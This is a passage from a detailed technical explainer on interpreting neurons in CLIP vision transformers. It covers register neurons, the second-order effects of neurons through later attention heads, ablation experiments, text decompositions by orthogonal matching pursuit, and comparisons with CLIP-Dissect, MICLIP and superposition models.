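When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero on all tokens, the model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell by 15.7 percentage points, from 71.3% to 55.6%. They describe this as a drop of about 20%, which is roughly right as a proportion of the original accuracy.

They then kept the neurons at zero and gave each head one additional key and value, averaged over 1,000 images. These vectors were the same for every image, so they carried no information about the image being classified. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, so most or all of the loss had come from the missing target for attention rather than from the loss of image-specific information from the register neurons.

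Such a target matters because, without it, the other tokens would receive its share of the attention. If a head gives an outlier token a weight of 0.6, the other tokens share the remaining 0.4. If the outlier loses nearly all its weight, the other weights increase by a factor of about 2.5, as long as the other tokens' keys and the class token's query stay the same. Every other neuron's weighted average through that head increases by the same factor, except for the part that came from the outlier token. Register neurons can therefore change the second-order effects of thousands of other neurons, but the formula includes none of this in the register neurons' own effects.

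The formula could still give the register neurons a large effect. They are highly active on tokens that receive a lot of attention, so their weighted averages should be large. But if these averages and the resulting vector were nearly the same for every image, mean-ablation would leave the effect in place and accuracy would not change. The effect could also be small because of the OV matrices. Jiang and colleagues cite a suggestion by Darcet and colleagues that OpenCLIP's heads map the outliers' long vectors to nearly zero when they compute values. Jiang and colleagues do not report the register neurons' second-order effects, so they do not test either possibility directly.

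The mechanism also exists in OpenAI's CLIP. Jiang and colleagues used about 1,000 photographs of objects with a misleading word written on them, which fools CLIP 50.5% of the time. When they used register neurons to move the outliers onto the patches containing the text, the rate fell to 7.5%. Painting over the text with its average colour gave nearly the same result, 7.6%. Moving the outliers changed about 0.02% of the model's neurons.

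### Reassessments in 2026

Setting a component to zero can exaggerate its importance, because that state may never have occurred in training. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, tested this on models that Meta trained with registers and without text. In the small version of DINOv3, setting the register tokens to zero at every layer reduced ImageNet accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. But replacing the registers with their averages, with random noise of the same mean and variance, or with registers from other images kept accuracy within about 0.1 points of the original.

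The effects on attention patterns differed just as much. In the last layer, Parodi and colleagues measured the difference between the original and altered patterns as 0.18 for zeros and 0.001 for averages, where 0 means identical. These models evidently need tokens that look like registers, but the results did not depend on the tokens' exact contents. Their models have trained register tokens, whereas the CLIP experiment switched off neurons in a model without any. Still, Jiang and colleagues found something similar when a constant key and value restored CLIP's accuracy.

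The outlier tokens contain information about the image. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on single tokens from the base-size OpenCLIP model. It reached 69.5% accuracy on ImageNet with an outlier token, 59.2% with an ordinary patch token and 75.8% with the class token. Earlier attention heads must have gathered much of the outlier token's information from other patches, so a neuron could affect the image embedding through two heads, by way of an outlier token. The experiment with the constant key and value suggests that CLIP doesn't need this route to classify ImageNet photographs, although other tasks might use it.

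In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on layer 8 of small DINOv2 models. Removing the five most active features reduced the similarity between the original and altered representations by 48.2% for register tokens but only 0.3% for outlier tokens. This may not show that outliers hardly matter, because the patches tested may have been fairly ordinary. Varma and colleagues defined outliers as the 2.37% of patches with the longest vectors, and Baxevanakis and colleagues found that the small DINOv2 model has no real outliers. Removing the five least active register features also reduced similarity nearly as much (47.1%) as removing the most active ones, so the drop is little evidence of what the features represent.

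Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that a token can receive unusually high attention without having a long vector, as happens in the large DINOv2 model, so register neurons may explain only some of the tokens that attract attention in vision transformers. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only neurons and that attention layers or position embeddings might also contribute to the outliers.

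It is also unclear why training produces outliers at all. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that long vectors are a late symptom of models learning early in training to store information about the main object in background patches. They measured how often the patch most similar to the class token lies inside the object's bounding box. For OpenCLIP's vision transformer, it did in 39.8% of images, and in 37.6% after adding registers had removed the long vectors. For OpenCLIP's ResNet, it did in 53.9%. The comparison uses the tokens' final vectors, not the attention weights, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that register neurons control where the class token attends.

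## Which layers, how many images, how many directions

The formula gives each neuron's contribution to the image embedding through later heads, but not how much CLIP depends on it. To measure that, Gandelsman and colleagues altered the embedding and classified the images again. They tested which layers' second-order effects matter most, how many images each neuron matters for, and whether a single direction is enough to describe a neuron's effect.

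In every test, the researchers replace some or all of a layer's second-order effects in each validation image's embedding and check whether the result still matches the right class name. The simplest version, mean-ablation, replaces them with each neuron's average effects over about 5,000 ImageNet training images.

These experiments change all 3,072 neurons of a layer at once, so the resulting accuracies are evidence about whole layers, not individual neurons.

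### The layers that matter most

In ViT-B/32, accuracy drops most when the researchers average out layer 8, 9 or 10. They plot the results for the individual layers but give an exact number only for layer 9, where accuracy falls from roughly 63% for the intact model to 29.6%.

Layer 11 can't show any drop, because no attention block follows it. Among the other layers, only the late ones have significant second-order effects, even though neurons in early layers have more later heads that could copy their contributions to the class token. A neuron in layer 0 has 132 such heads, compared with 12 for a neuron in layer 10. The number of later heads therefore doesn't reliably predict how much a layer contributes.

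The direct effects of the attention layers fit this pattern, since a neuron's second-order effect is its share of what later heads add directly to the embedding. Gandelsman and colleagues found that attention layers 9 to 11 have the largest direct effects in ViT-B/32, and these layers come right after the neurons that matter most. Their heads could draw on neurons in any earlier layer, but the ablations suggest that most of the useful contributions come from neurons in the few layers just before them.

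When an earlier neuron changes what a later neuron writes, the formula counts that change as part of the later neuron's effect. The layer profile therefore shows which layers' neurons write the information that attention heads copy into the embedding. The network may have first computed that information several layers earlier.

### A larger model and other images

Gandelsman and colleagues repeated the ablations on a ViT-L/14 model trained on LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs. They used 5,000 images, 10% of the ImageNet validation set. The drops were smaller than in ViT-B/32 and spread over more layers. In both models, the neurons with the largest second-order effects came just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects.

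Smaller drops don't necessarily mean that neurons matter less in the larger model. Each ablation removes only one layer's contribution, so the drop depends on how the neurons' total contribution is spread across layers. Suppose an image's similarity to "dog" is 0.03 higher than its similarity to "cat", and that neurons add 0.12 to this gap while the rest of the network subtracts 0.09. If three layers supply 0.04 each, averaging out one of them turns the gap into −0.01 and the label changes to cat. If six layers supply the same 0.12 in shares of 0.02, averaging out one leaves a gap of 0.01 and the label stays the same.

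ViT-L/14 has 24 layers and ViT-B/32 has 12, so the larger model may well spread the work across more layers. But the two models were also trained on different data, since the ViT-B/32 model is OpenAI's, so the comparison can't show whether the flatter profile comes from the model's size or its training.

The researchers also replicated the ablations on ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. This is useful because a pattern found only in ImageNet's photographs could depend on something those photographs share. The researchers present both replications as plots, so the sizes of the drops are harder to compare than those for layer 9 of ViT-B/32.

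### How many images a neuron matters for

A neuron's second-order effect on an image is a vector, and the vector's length, or norm, shows how far the neuron moves the embedding. To test how selective neurons are, Gandelsman and colleagues split each neuron's images by this length and ran the layer ablation in two further versions:

- They kept each neuron's effect on the images where it is longest and replaced it with the average on all the others. Accuracy barely changed.
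- They replaced each neuron's effect on the 100 images where it is longest and kept it on all the others. Accuracy dropped significantly.

Each neuron has its own list of top images, so the neurons that keep their effects differ from one image to the next. A photograph of a beach might be on the lists of a few dozen neurons, and a photograph of a dentist's chair on the lists of a few dozen others. In the first version of the test, CLIP classifies nearly as well as before when only these neurons keep their effects. In the second, its accuracy falls when they lose their effects, even though the thousands of other neurons in the layer keep theirs.

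Mean-ablation keeps the part of a neuron's effect that is the same for every image, so a neuron can have a large effect on an image without mattering in this sense. The result measures how often a neuron's effect differs from its average by enough to influence the label. The neuron may be active on many more images.

### Where "less than 2%" comes from

Gandelsman and colleagues say in their abstract that each neuron's effect is significant for less than 2% of images, and in their introduction that the share is about 2%. The 100 images in the ablation match that figure only if the neurons' lists come from a set of about 5,000 images. They are 0.2% of the full validation set of 50,000.

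The difference affects how strong the result is. The last column below is the number of neurons in the layer multiplied by how often each one keeps its effect.

| Images in the ranking | Share made up by 100 images | Neurons per layer that keep their effect on an average image |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2% | about 61 of 3,072 |
| 50,000 | 0.2% | about 6 of 3,072 |

If the ranking covered all 50,000 images, about six neurons per image would account for nearly all of the useful effect that a layer's neurons have through later heads. That would be much more surprising than 61 per image, and some images would probably not be on any neuron's list.

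The paper doesn't settle which reading is right, but the one with 5,000 images and 2% seems more likely. An appendix mentions a cut-off at the 98th percentile of the norms, which leaves 2% of images above it. The researchers also used 10% of the validation set both for ViT-L/14 and when they picked example images for individual neurons. The instructions for their code, in the copy on Ecosyste.ms, refer to "subsampled ImageNet data" without giving a size. However, the paper describes the accuracies as results for the whole test set, which supports the other reading.

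The 2% comes from the cut-off the researchers chose. The paper doesn't describe how accuracy changes with the cut-off, so the point at which a neuron's effect stops mattering could be lower. That point could also differ a lot between neurons, since the test applies the same cut-off to all of them and measures only their combined influence.

The share also depends on the dataset. ImageNet has 50 validation images for each of its 1,000 classes, so 2% of the images is equivalent to 20 classes. About 120 of the classes are dog breeds, which make up 12% of the images. A neuron that pushed every dog's embedding towards "dog" would lose its effect on at least five out of six dogs in the first version of the test. Accuracy hardly fell, so either such neurons are rare or CLIP can classify ImageNet photographs without their weaker effects. On a dataset of pet photographs, the same neuron could matter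 for half of the images.

### Approximating the effect with one direction

A layer-9 neuron's second-order effect can vary along up to 24 directions, one for each later attention head. Gandelsman and colleagues tested whether one direction is enough to describe it. If so, the neuron has a single vector in the joint embedding space that one can compare with text.

The researchers find this direction with principal component analysis. A neuron's effects on different images are points in the embedding space, and the first principal component is the direction along which these points are most spread out. The researchers compute it from the neuron's largest effects among the 5,000 training images, so images on which the neuron has little effect don't influence the result.

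The paper doesn't state how many of the longest effects it uses. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, later applied the same method to CLIP's ResNet models. They used the 50 longest effects from 1,000 images in one experiment and the 100 longest from 5,000 images in another.

The approximation for one neuron on one image is then:

effect ≈ x · r + b

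Here r is the neuron's direction and b is its average effect over the 5,000 training images, and both are the same for every image. The coefficient x is a single number that varies by image and measures how far the effect extends along r.

Suppose, in two dimensions, that a neuron has the average effect b = (0.1, 0.1) and the direction r = (0.8, 0.6), and that its effect on an image is (1.0, 0.6). The difference from the average is (0.9, 0.5). Its extent along r is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.02, so the approximation is:

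1.02 · (0.8, 0.6) + (0.1, 0.1) ≈ (0.92, 0.71)

This misses the true effect by a vector of length 0.14. (The paper defines x as the norm of the projection of the effect itself onto r. Taken literally, that would count part of the average twice and lose the sign, so the researchers presumably subtract the average first, as in this example.)

"Second-Order Effects of CLIP Neurons" tests the approximation by replacing the second-order effect of every neuron in a layer with x · r + b on every test image. Accuracy stayed close to the intact model's for each layer tested. Because the directions came from separate training images, the result can't be an artefact of fitting them to the test set.

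The test is demanding only for layers 8 to 10. In the early layers, the averages b alone preserve most of the accuracy, so almost any approximation that includes b would pass. In layer 9, b alone leaves an accuracy of 29.6%, about 34 points below the baseline. Adding x · r, which uses one number per neuron and image, recovers nearly all of that loss.

Calculating x still requires the full second-order effect. The test shows that one direction is enough when each image gets its best possible coefficient, which is what matters for describing the neuron in words.

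### Half the variance and nearly all the accuracy

The approximation leaves out much of what the neurons do, although accuracy hardly falls. In layer 9, the first principal component explains 48.2% of the variance of the second-order effects, where variance means squared distance from the average. In the example above, the squared distance is 0.9² + 0.5² = 1.06, and 1.04 of it lies along r, so r explains 98%. If r explained only 48.2% for an image, the effect would deviate from its average at an angle of about 46 degrees to r.

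For the indirect effects, the first component explains only 11.0%, which corresponds to an angle of about 71 degrees. Some of this difference follows from the definitions. An even spread would give the first component about 4% for a layer-9 neuron's second-order effects, which vary in at most 24 dimensions, and 0.2% for indirect effects, which can vary in all 512. Still, the 48.2% for second-order effects is far above what the 24-dimension limit alone would produce.

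Half the variance could be enough for nearly all the accuracy for several reasons. One is that much of the remaining variance may come from images on which the neuron matters little. Suppose a neuron's effect differs from its average by a distance of 5 on 100 images and by 0.7 on the other 4,900. The squared distances sum to 2,500 for the 100 images and 2,401 for the rest. If all the large differences lie along r and none of the small ones do, r explains 51% of the variance but captures everything that affects the label. This explanation applies only if the variance was measured over all the images, and the paper doesn't make clear whether it was or whether only the longest effects were used.

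The errors of different neurons could also partly cancel, because accuracy depends on the sum of the neurons' effects and errors in unrelated directions add up slowly. Suppose that 60 neurons each move an embedding one unit towards "dog" and one unit in a different random direction, so that "dog" accounts for half of the squared length of each neuron's effect. Together, they move the embedding 60 units towards "dog" and only about √60 ≈ 7.7 units in other directions, which is 1.6% of the total squared length. If the neurons shared the same second direction, the errors would add up to 60 units and the approximation would fail. Gandelsman and colleagues do not report how the errors of different neurons are related, but their accuracy result makes large shared errors unlikely, at least in directions that separate ImageNet classes.

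Some errors also don't affect classification. If the missing part of an effect would have raised the similarity to "dog" and "cat" by the same amount, leaving it out doesn't change which similarity is higher. Such errors could matter more for other uses of CLIP, such as finding the most similar photograph in a collection, which depends on the whole embedding.

Gandelsman and colleagues call the second-order effect "approximately rank 1". A table of a neuron's effects, with one row per image, has rank 1 if every row is a multiple of the same vector. The experiment supports a claim about function, that CLIP assigns nearly the same ImageNet labels if each neuron in a layer can write in only one direction. Geometrically, the layer-9 effects are not close to rank 1, because about half of their variance is in other directions. On a particular image, a neuron may also write something that its direction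 doesn't describe.

One direction per neuron works less well in CLIP's ResNet models. Bu and Gandelsman found that it lowers ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9% in one model and from 73.9% to 71.0% in a larger one. Their test was also harder, because they rebuilt the entire image embedding from the approximations, whereas the test on ViT-B/32 approximates the second-order effects of one layer and leaves the rest of the embedding exact. Approximating layers 8, 9 and 10 of ViT-B/32 together would be a closer comparison.

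## Describing a neuron's effect with text

A neuron direction is a vector in CLIP's joint embedding space, where every text also has an embedding. Gandelsman and colleagues describe each neuron automatically by approximating its direction as a weighted sum of text embeddings. The texts in the sum serve as the neuron's description.

### Comparing a direction with words

When a neuron shifts the image embedding by x · r, the embedding's dot product with a text embedding t changes by x · ⟨r, t⟩. If r has a dot product of 0.8 with "ship" and x is 2, the neuron adds 1.6 to the image's dot product with "ship". If a text embedding is orthogonal to r, its dot product with the image doesn't change. The dot products between r and text embeddings therefore show which captions the neuron makes a better match for the image. The neuron's output vector w can't be compared with text in this way because it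 is in the residual stream, a 768-dimensional space that contains no text embeddings.

A sparse text decomposition avoids much of the repetition that tends to occur in a simple list of the texts most similar to r. Each new text in the decomposition has to account for a part of the direction that the earlier texts don't cover. If a neuron writes towards both cars and ships, and slightly more towards cars, the top of the simple list could be "car", "cars", "automobile" and "vehicle", without "ship".

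### Orthogonal matching pursuit

The decomposition has the form:

r ≈ γ₁t₁ + γ₂t₂ + … + γₘtₘ

Each t is the embedding of a text from a large pool, each γ is its weight, and m is the number of texts allowed. Trying every combination is impossible, since there are about 3 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose just four texts from a pool of 30,000. Gandelsman and colleagues use orthogonal matching pursuit, which Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad published in 1993. It picks one text at a time:

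1. Find the text whose embedding has the largest dot product, ignoring the sign, with what remains of the direction. At the start, the whole direction remains.
2. Refit the weights of all the texts picked so far, so that their weighted sum is as close as possible to the direction.
3. Subtract this sum from the direction to get the new remainder, and repeat until there are m texts.

Suppose the direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the pool has three texts.

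| Text | Embedding | Dot product with the direction | Dot product with the remainder after "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ship" | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.224 |
| "car" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0 |
| "snow" | (0, 1) | 0.60 | −0.168 |

"Car" comes first, with a weight of 0.96. Subtracting 0.96 · (0.6, 0.8) leaves a remainder of (0.224, −0.168). "Ship" fits this remainder best, so it comes second. Refitting both weights gives 0.75 for "car" and 0.35 for "ship", and the fit is exact:

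0.75 · (0.6, 0.8) + 0.35 · (1, 0) = (0.8, 0.6)

Without refitting, the weights would stay at 0.96 and 0.224, and the sum would be (0.8, 0.768), which misses the target. Refitting also leaves the remainder at right angles (hence "orthogonal") to every text already in the sum, so the procedure never picks the same text twice.

### Reading the weights

A text's weight depends on the other texts chosen, not only on its similarity to the direction. In the example, "snow" gets no weight, although the neuron raises an image's dot product with "snow" by 0.6 for each unit of x, because "car" and "ship" already account for that increase. Later texts fit what the earlier ones left over, so a text far down the list may correct an earlier choice without describing anything the neuron responds to.

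Weights can also be negative, because Gandelsman and colleagues used scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.orthogonal_mp*, which limits the number of non-zero weights but not their signs. If "ship" were missing from the pool in the example, the procedure would pick "snow" second, and the weights would be 1.33 for "car" and −0.47 for "snow". The neuron would still push images towards "snow", but the weight would be negative because "car" on its own overshoots in that direction.

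The sign of r is also arbitrary, because a principal component determines a line but not which way r points along it. Reversing r flips the sign of x for every image, so x · r + b stays the same, but every weight in the decomposition changes sign. Whether two texts' weights have the same sign is therefore informative, but the sign of a single weight means little unless the researchers have fixed the direction of r. Gandelsman and colleagues don't describe a rule for choosing it.

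### The text pools and the reconstruction test

The researchers built two kinds of text pool. The first contains the 10,000 or 30,000 most common English words. The second contains image descriptions written by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). For each ImageNet class, they asked ChatGPT for 40 short characteristics that hold for almost all images of the class, without the class name. The prompt suggested patterns such as texture, location, artistic style and season. The 1,000 classes gave about 28,000 different descriptions.

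To test the decompositions, the researchers replaced every layer-9 neuron's second-order effect with x · r̂ + b, where r̂ is the weighted sum of texts that approximates r. They then measured zero-shot accuracy on 10% of the ImageNet validation set, using 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 texts per neuron. With 128 texts, accuracy approached that of the original model. Full descriptions gave higher accuracy than single words when each neuron had few texts, but the difference disappeared with larger sets.

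The descriptions may do better than the common words partly because ChatGPT wrote them for the same 1,000 classes that CLIP then had to tell apart, whereas the common words come from general English. Some descriptions, such as "Image with a Border Terrier jumping", even name an ImageNet class, although ChatGPT was instructed to leave class names out.

The result for 128 texts is also weaker evidence than it looks. The embedding space has 512 dimensions, so 512 linearly independent text embeddings can reproduce any direction exactly, even if the texts are unrelated to it. On average, 128 texts chosen at random would capture a quarter of the squared length of a random direction, and matching pursuit can do better by choosing its 128 from a pool of up to 30,000. Decomposing random directions with the same method would show how much of the accuracy comes from having many texts, but Gandelsman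 and colleagues do not report this control. Their test shows that the weighted sum preserves what matters for classification, but not that each text in the sum is a good label.

### Three decompositions

The published examples list the top four of the 128 texts in each neuron's decomposition. The table below shows three layer-9 neurons from ViT-B/32, with the image descriptions shortened.

| Neuron | Image descriptions | Common words |
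|---|---|---|
| 4 | + falling snowflakes; + a person in extreme weather; − a bucket on a building site; + a holiday service | + snowy; + frost; + closings; + advent |
| 974 | − a race; − a running dog in silhouette; − a fishing competition; + a hammerhead shark in silhouette | + runners; + races; − dolphin; + expiration |
| 2914 | + a stretch limousine; + a pinstriped suit; + a celebrity caricature; + a Bullmastiff's neck folds | + motorhome; + yacht; + cirrus; + cabriolet |

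For neuron 4, the descriptions from both pools suggest winter. "Closings" and "advent" are less obvious than "snowy", but they fit because schools close and churches hold Christmas services in winter. The bucket is probably a correction, like "snow" in the worked example.

Neuron 974 shows the problem with signs. Races have a minus sign in one column and a plus sign in the other, while sea animals have the opposite signs. One would expect this if the researchers had computed the direction twice and it had come out reversed the second time. Both columns put races and sea animals on opposite sides, but they don't show which side the neuron pushes images towards.

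Neuron 2914 writes towards both vehicles and boats, and Gandelsman and colleagues use it as an example of a neuron with several unrelated concepts.

The researchers checked the descriptions against the validation images on which each neuron has its largest second-order effect. They report that the texts match the objects in the top ten images, and they show this for eight neurons. They judged the matches by eye, without independent raters or a score across the whole layer, so the check doesn't measure how often the descriptions are wrong.

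### Finding the concepts in one image

The descriptions can also be combined to list the concepts in a single image. For a given image, the researchers select the active neurons, meaning those whose second-order effect is longer than the 98th percentile of the lengths across ImageNet images. Each word in the pool then gets a score:

score of word j = Σₙ γⱼ,ₙ · ‖effect of neuron n on the image‖

The sum runs over the active neurons, and γⱼ,ₙ is the weight of word j in neuron n's decomposition. The ten words with the highest scores describe the image.

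Suppose three neurons are active on a photograph of a beach. One has an effect of length 3 and a weight of 0.6 on "beach", so "beach" scores 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Another has an effect of length 2 and a weight of 0.7 on "shore", which scores 1.4. The third also has an effect of length 2, with a weight of 0.6 on "sand", which scores 1.2. The top word, "beach", comes from only one neuron, although the effects of all three relate to the same scene.

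Gandelsman and colleagues found that between 29 and 59 neurons in layer 9, less than 2% of the layer, were active on each image they show. The top ten words for each image related to its objects and their locations. But the top word appeared in the decompositions of only one or two of the active neurons. This surprised the researchers, who had argued that many CLIP neurons encode the same concept.

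The beach example suggests one way to reconcile the two findings. Matching pursuit chooses from 30,000 words, so it can assign different near-synonyms to neurons with nearly the same direction. Their shared meaning then doesn't show up as a shared word. Counting neurons with similar directions would test this explanation better than counting words.

The score also depends on the sign of each direction, because the length of an effect is never negative. If a neuron's r points the wrong way, the words that best describe its effect will have negative weights, which lower their scores. The published examples are qualitative, so it's hard to judge how often this happens. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge other ways to extract an image's concepts, such as decomposing the image embedding into texts.

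### Labels from the images that activate a neuron

Most earlier methods label a neuron by the images that activate it. Network Dissection (2017) compares the regions where a neuron is most active with regions that people have labelled pixel by pixel. It therefore needs a dataset with such labels and can only assign concepts from that dataset.

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, removed both requirements by using CLIP as the labelling tool. The neurons under study can belong to any vision network. Their method has three steps:

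1. Run a set of unlabelled images and a list of words through CLIP, and record how well each word matches each image.
2. Run the same images through the network under study and record the neuron's average activation on each one.
3. Label the neuron with the word whose matches best follow its activations.

The choice of score in the last step matters a great deal. Oikarinen and Weng got their best results with a score based on the 100 images with the highest activations. It is higher for words that fit these images but don't fit the top images of neurons in general. In a simplified case with one top image, suppose CLIP gives "snow" a probability of 0.3 and "outdoors" 0.4, and their average probabilities across the layer's neurons are 0.02 and 0.2. "Snow" scores ln(0.3 / 0.02) ≈ 2.7 and "outdoors" scores ln(0.4 / 0.2) ≈ 0.7, so the label is "snow".

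CLIP-Dissect's labels were evaluated mainly on the final layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where the correct answer is known because each output neuron stands for one class. Choosing from the 1,000 class names, CLIP-Dissect found the exact class for 95.0% of the neurons, while plain cosine similarity between activations and matches found it for 15.9%. CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers in under four minutes, compared with more than four hours for Network Dissection. For 500 randomly chosen neurons, the descriptions were a good match 65.5% of the time on average.

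CLIP-Dissect describes a neuron using the images that activate it, yet it named the right breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed neurons when its set of photographs contained no dogs. Faint resemblances to dogs in pictures of other things gave it enough information to tell the breeds apart.

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), by Bai, Iyer and colleagues, replaces the fixed word list with generated text. The method adds cropped versions of the images to bring out small details. A captioning model and GPT then turn a neuron's top images into candidate concepts. Finally, the method generates new images of each candidate and uses the neuron's activations on them to choose the best candidate. This tests each label on images that weren't used to propose it, but it still tests what activates the neuron rather than the neuron's effect.

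A neuron's contribution can differ from what activates it. The register neurons that Jiang and colleagues found are an extreme case. A label based on their activating images might be "plain background", but neither that label nor a second-order description would capture their influence on where later heads attend.

### Labels from what a unit does to the output

The case for labeling neurons by their effects comes mostly from research on language models. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, argue that a complete description of a feature (a neuron or a direction inside the model) needs both the inputs that activate it and the outputs it promotes. One of their examples is a feature that activates on sentences about competition in business and finance and makes words about war more likely. Both facts are needed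 to tell that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

They compared three ways of writing descriptions, each of which gives its evidence to a language model to summarise:

- the sentences on which the feature is most active
- the words that score highest when one applies the logit lens to the feature's vector
- the words whose scores change most when researchers amplify the feature in a running model

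Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. For the output test, the researchers separately amplified the feature and two random ones while the model wrote text, and a judge model had to pick the text that matched the description, which it would do a third of the time by guessing.

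Descriptions from activating sentences usually scored best on the input test, and the two kinds based on outputs usually scored best on the output test, often by margins of up to 15–30%. Combining all three kinds consistently did better than any one of them, except that a more elaborate version of the activation method still scored higher on the input test. The researchers also read the descriptions of 100 features that had passed both tests. The activating sentences and the output words gave similar descriptions for only 41 of these features, and the researchers saw no clear relation between the two for 13.

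The models were all language models (Gemma-2 2B, two versions of Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 small), so none of the evidence concerns images. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe their output test as fairly noisy. Its scores were much lower for features in MLP layers (45–50) than for those in the residual stream (about 66), which matters for CLIP because its neurons are in MLP layers.

The logit lens worked well in these language models, but in CLIP it captures only a neuron's direct effect, so it isn't a good substitute for second-order descriptions.

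### MICLIP: learning from inputs and outputs together

In *MICLIP*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the two-sided idea to vision models. They train a linear map from a layer's activations on an image to a vector in CLIP's embedding space, using 100,000 ImageNet images and keeping CLIP's encoders frozen. Training pulls this vector towards both CLIP's embedding of the image (the input) and CLIP's embedding of the label that the network predicted (the output).

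Because the map is linear, the vector for a set of activations is the sum of one vector per unit, each multiplied by that unit's activation. The researchers can therefore pass a single unit through the map and compare the result with text by cosine similarity, much as Gandelsman and colleagues do with a neuron direction.

A second-order direction is computed from CLIP's weights and attention patterns, so it reflects an actual path through the network, while MICLIP's map comes from statistical patterns between activations, images and predictions. If a unit is usually active when the network predicts "dog", the map may place it near "dog" even if later layers don't use its output. Only an intervention can show whether the unit influences the prediction.

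Shi and colleagues first repeated Oikarinen and Weng's test on the final layer. MICLIP gave every output neuron of a ResNet-50 and of an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 the right class name, while CLIP-Dissect scored 95.6% and 95.0%. But choosing the class with the highest average activation scored 99.4% on both networks, so the test does little to distinguish good methods. It also favours MICLIP, whose training uses the network's predicted labels.

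The interventions are more informative. For each ImageNet class, the researchers selected the five neurons or sparse autoencoder features in a late layer most closely tied to that class, and either doubled their activations or set them to zero. The table shows the change in CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy, in percentage points, from a baseline of 61.12%.

| How the units were chosen | Neurons doubled | Neurons zeroed | Features doubled | Features zeroed |
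|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average activation | −8.05 | −23.30 | +0.43 | −15.94 |
| CLIP-Dissect | −0.04 | −1.16 | +4.85 | −11.05 |
| MICLIP | +1.10 | −1.50 | +5.88 | −17.70 |

Doubling well-chosen units should raise accuracy, and zeroing them should lower it. The units MICLIP chose had both effects. The changes were larger than CLIP-Dissect's for the sparse autoencoder's features, but small for individual neurons. Neurons chosen by average activation did far more damage to accuracy, whether doubled or zeroed, perhaps because this method picks neurons that matter for many classes. In the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16, zeroing MICLIP's neurons lowered accuracy by only 0.04 points.

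Shi and colleagues also trained versions of the map with only one of the two targets. The version with predicted labels alone had slightly larger effects than the full method in the ResNet-50 and the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16. On a texture dataset not used in training, the version with images alone had the largest effects. Doubling its features raised CLIP's accuracy by 2.84 points, compared with 2.00 for the full method and 1.15 for predicted labels alone. Combining the targets worked best for CLIP's features on ImageNet, but elsewhere it was more of a compromise between the two.

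### Whether anyone has compared the methods directly

None of these papers compares second-order descriptions with the alternatives. Gandelsman and colleagues mention CLIP-Dissect only as related work. Shi and colleagues cite the second-order method as evidence for studying outputs but don't include it among their baselines.

Their results can't replace a comparison either, because the two papers use "neuron" to mean different things. In MICLIP, a neuron is one dimension of a layer's output, which in a transformer is one entry of the residual stream. An MLP neuron's output vector usually spreads over many of those entries.

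The final-layer test can't be used on CLIP, which has no output neuron for each class. But researchers could adapt Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test by amplifying one layer-9 neuron on a set of ordinary images and measuring which texts the image embeddings move towards. If the embeddings moved more towards the neuron's second-order texts than towards its CLIP-Dissect label, that would favour the second-order description. Later layers might partly cancel the change, as they seem to do when researchers ablate layer 9, so it would help to measure the shift that comes through later attention heads separately from the total shift.

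## Several unrelated concepts in one neuron

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts or writes several into the output, and monosemantic if it has only one. In the abstract of their neuron paper, Gandelsman and colleagues claim that each CLIP neuron corresponds to multiple, often unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. In the results section, they claim only that some neurons do. Their evidence for both claims is a set of examples, mainly neuron 2914 in layer 9 of ViT-B/32.

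### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons, so some features have to share neurons. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a car".

Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three concepts:

| Concept in the image | Neuron A | Neuron B |
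|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 0 |
| Snow | 0 | 1 |
| Ship | 1 | 1 |

Neuron A is active for cars and ships, and neuron B is active for snow and ships, so both are polysemantic. Later layers can still distinguish the three concepts because they receive both neurons' activations. But a car in the snow activates both neurons, just as a ship does, so later layers can't tell the two apart. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

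A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. If the layer only had to represent cars and snow, it could store cars as (1, 1) and snow as (1, 0). Neuron A would respond to both, even though the layer has as many neurons as features.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, model which features get a neuron mostly to themselves. Each feature has an importance w, which reflects how much it helps the network, and an isolation score s, the ratio of signal to interference in the neuron that captures it best. The network maximises Σ w · log(1 + s), while the sum of the scores can't exceed a budget proportional to the number of neurons. The solution is s = w/λ − 1, or zero if that is negative, with λ chosen so that the scores use up the budget.

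For three features with importance 6, 3 and 1 and a budget of 2, the scores are 1.67, 0.33 and 0. Raising the budget to 8 increases them to 5.6, 2.3 and 0.1. The most important feature's share of the variance in its neuron rises from 63% to 85%, while the least important feature is still almost entirely mixed with others. In this model, a larger network has cleaner neurons for its main features but still has many polysemantic neurons.

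### Neuron 2914

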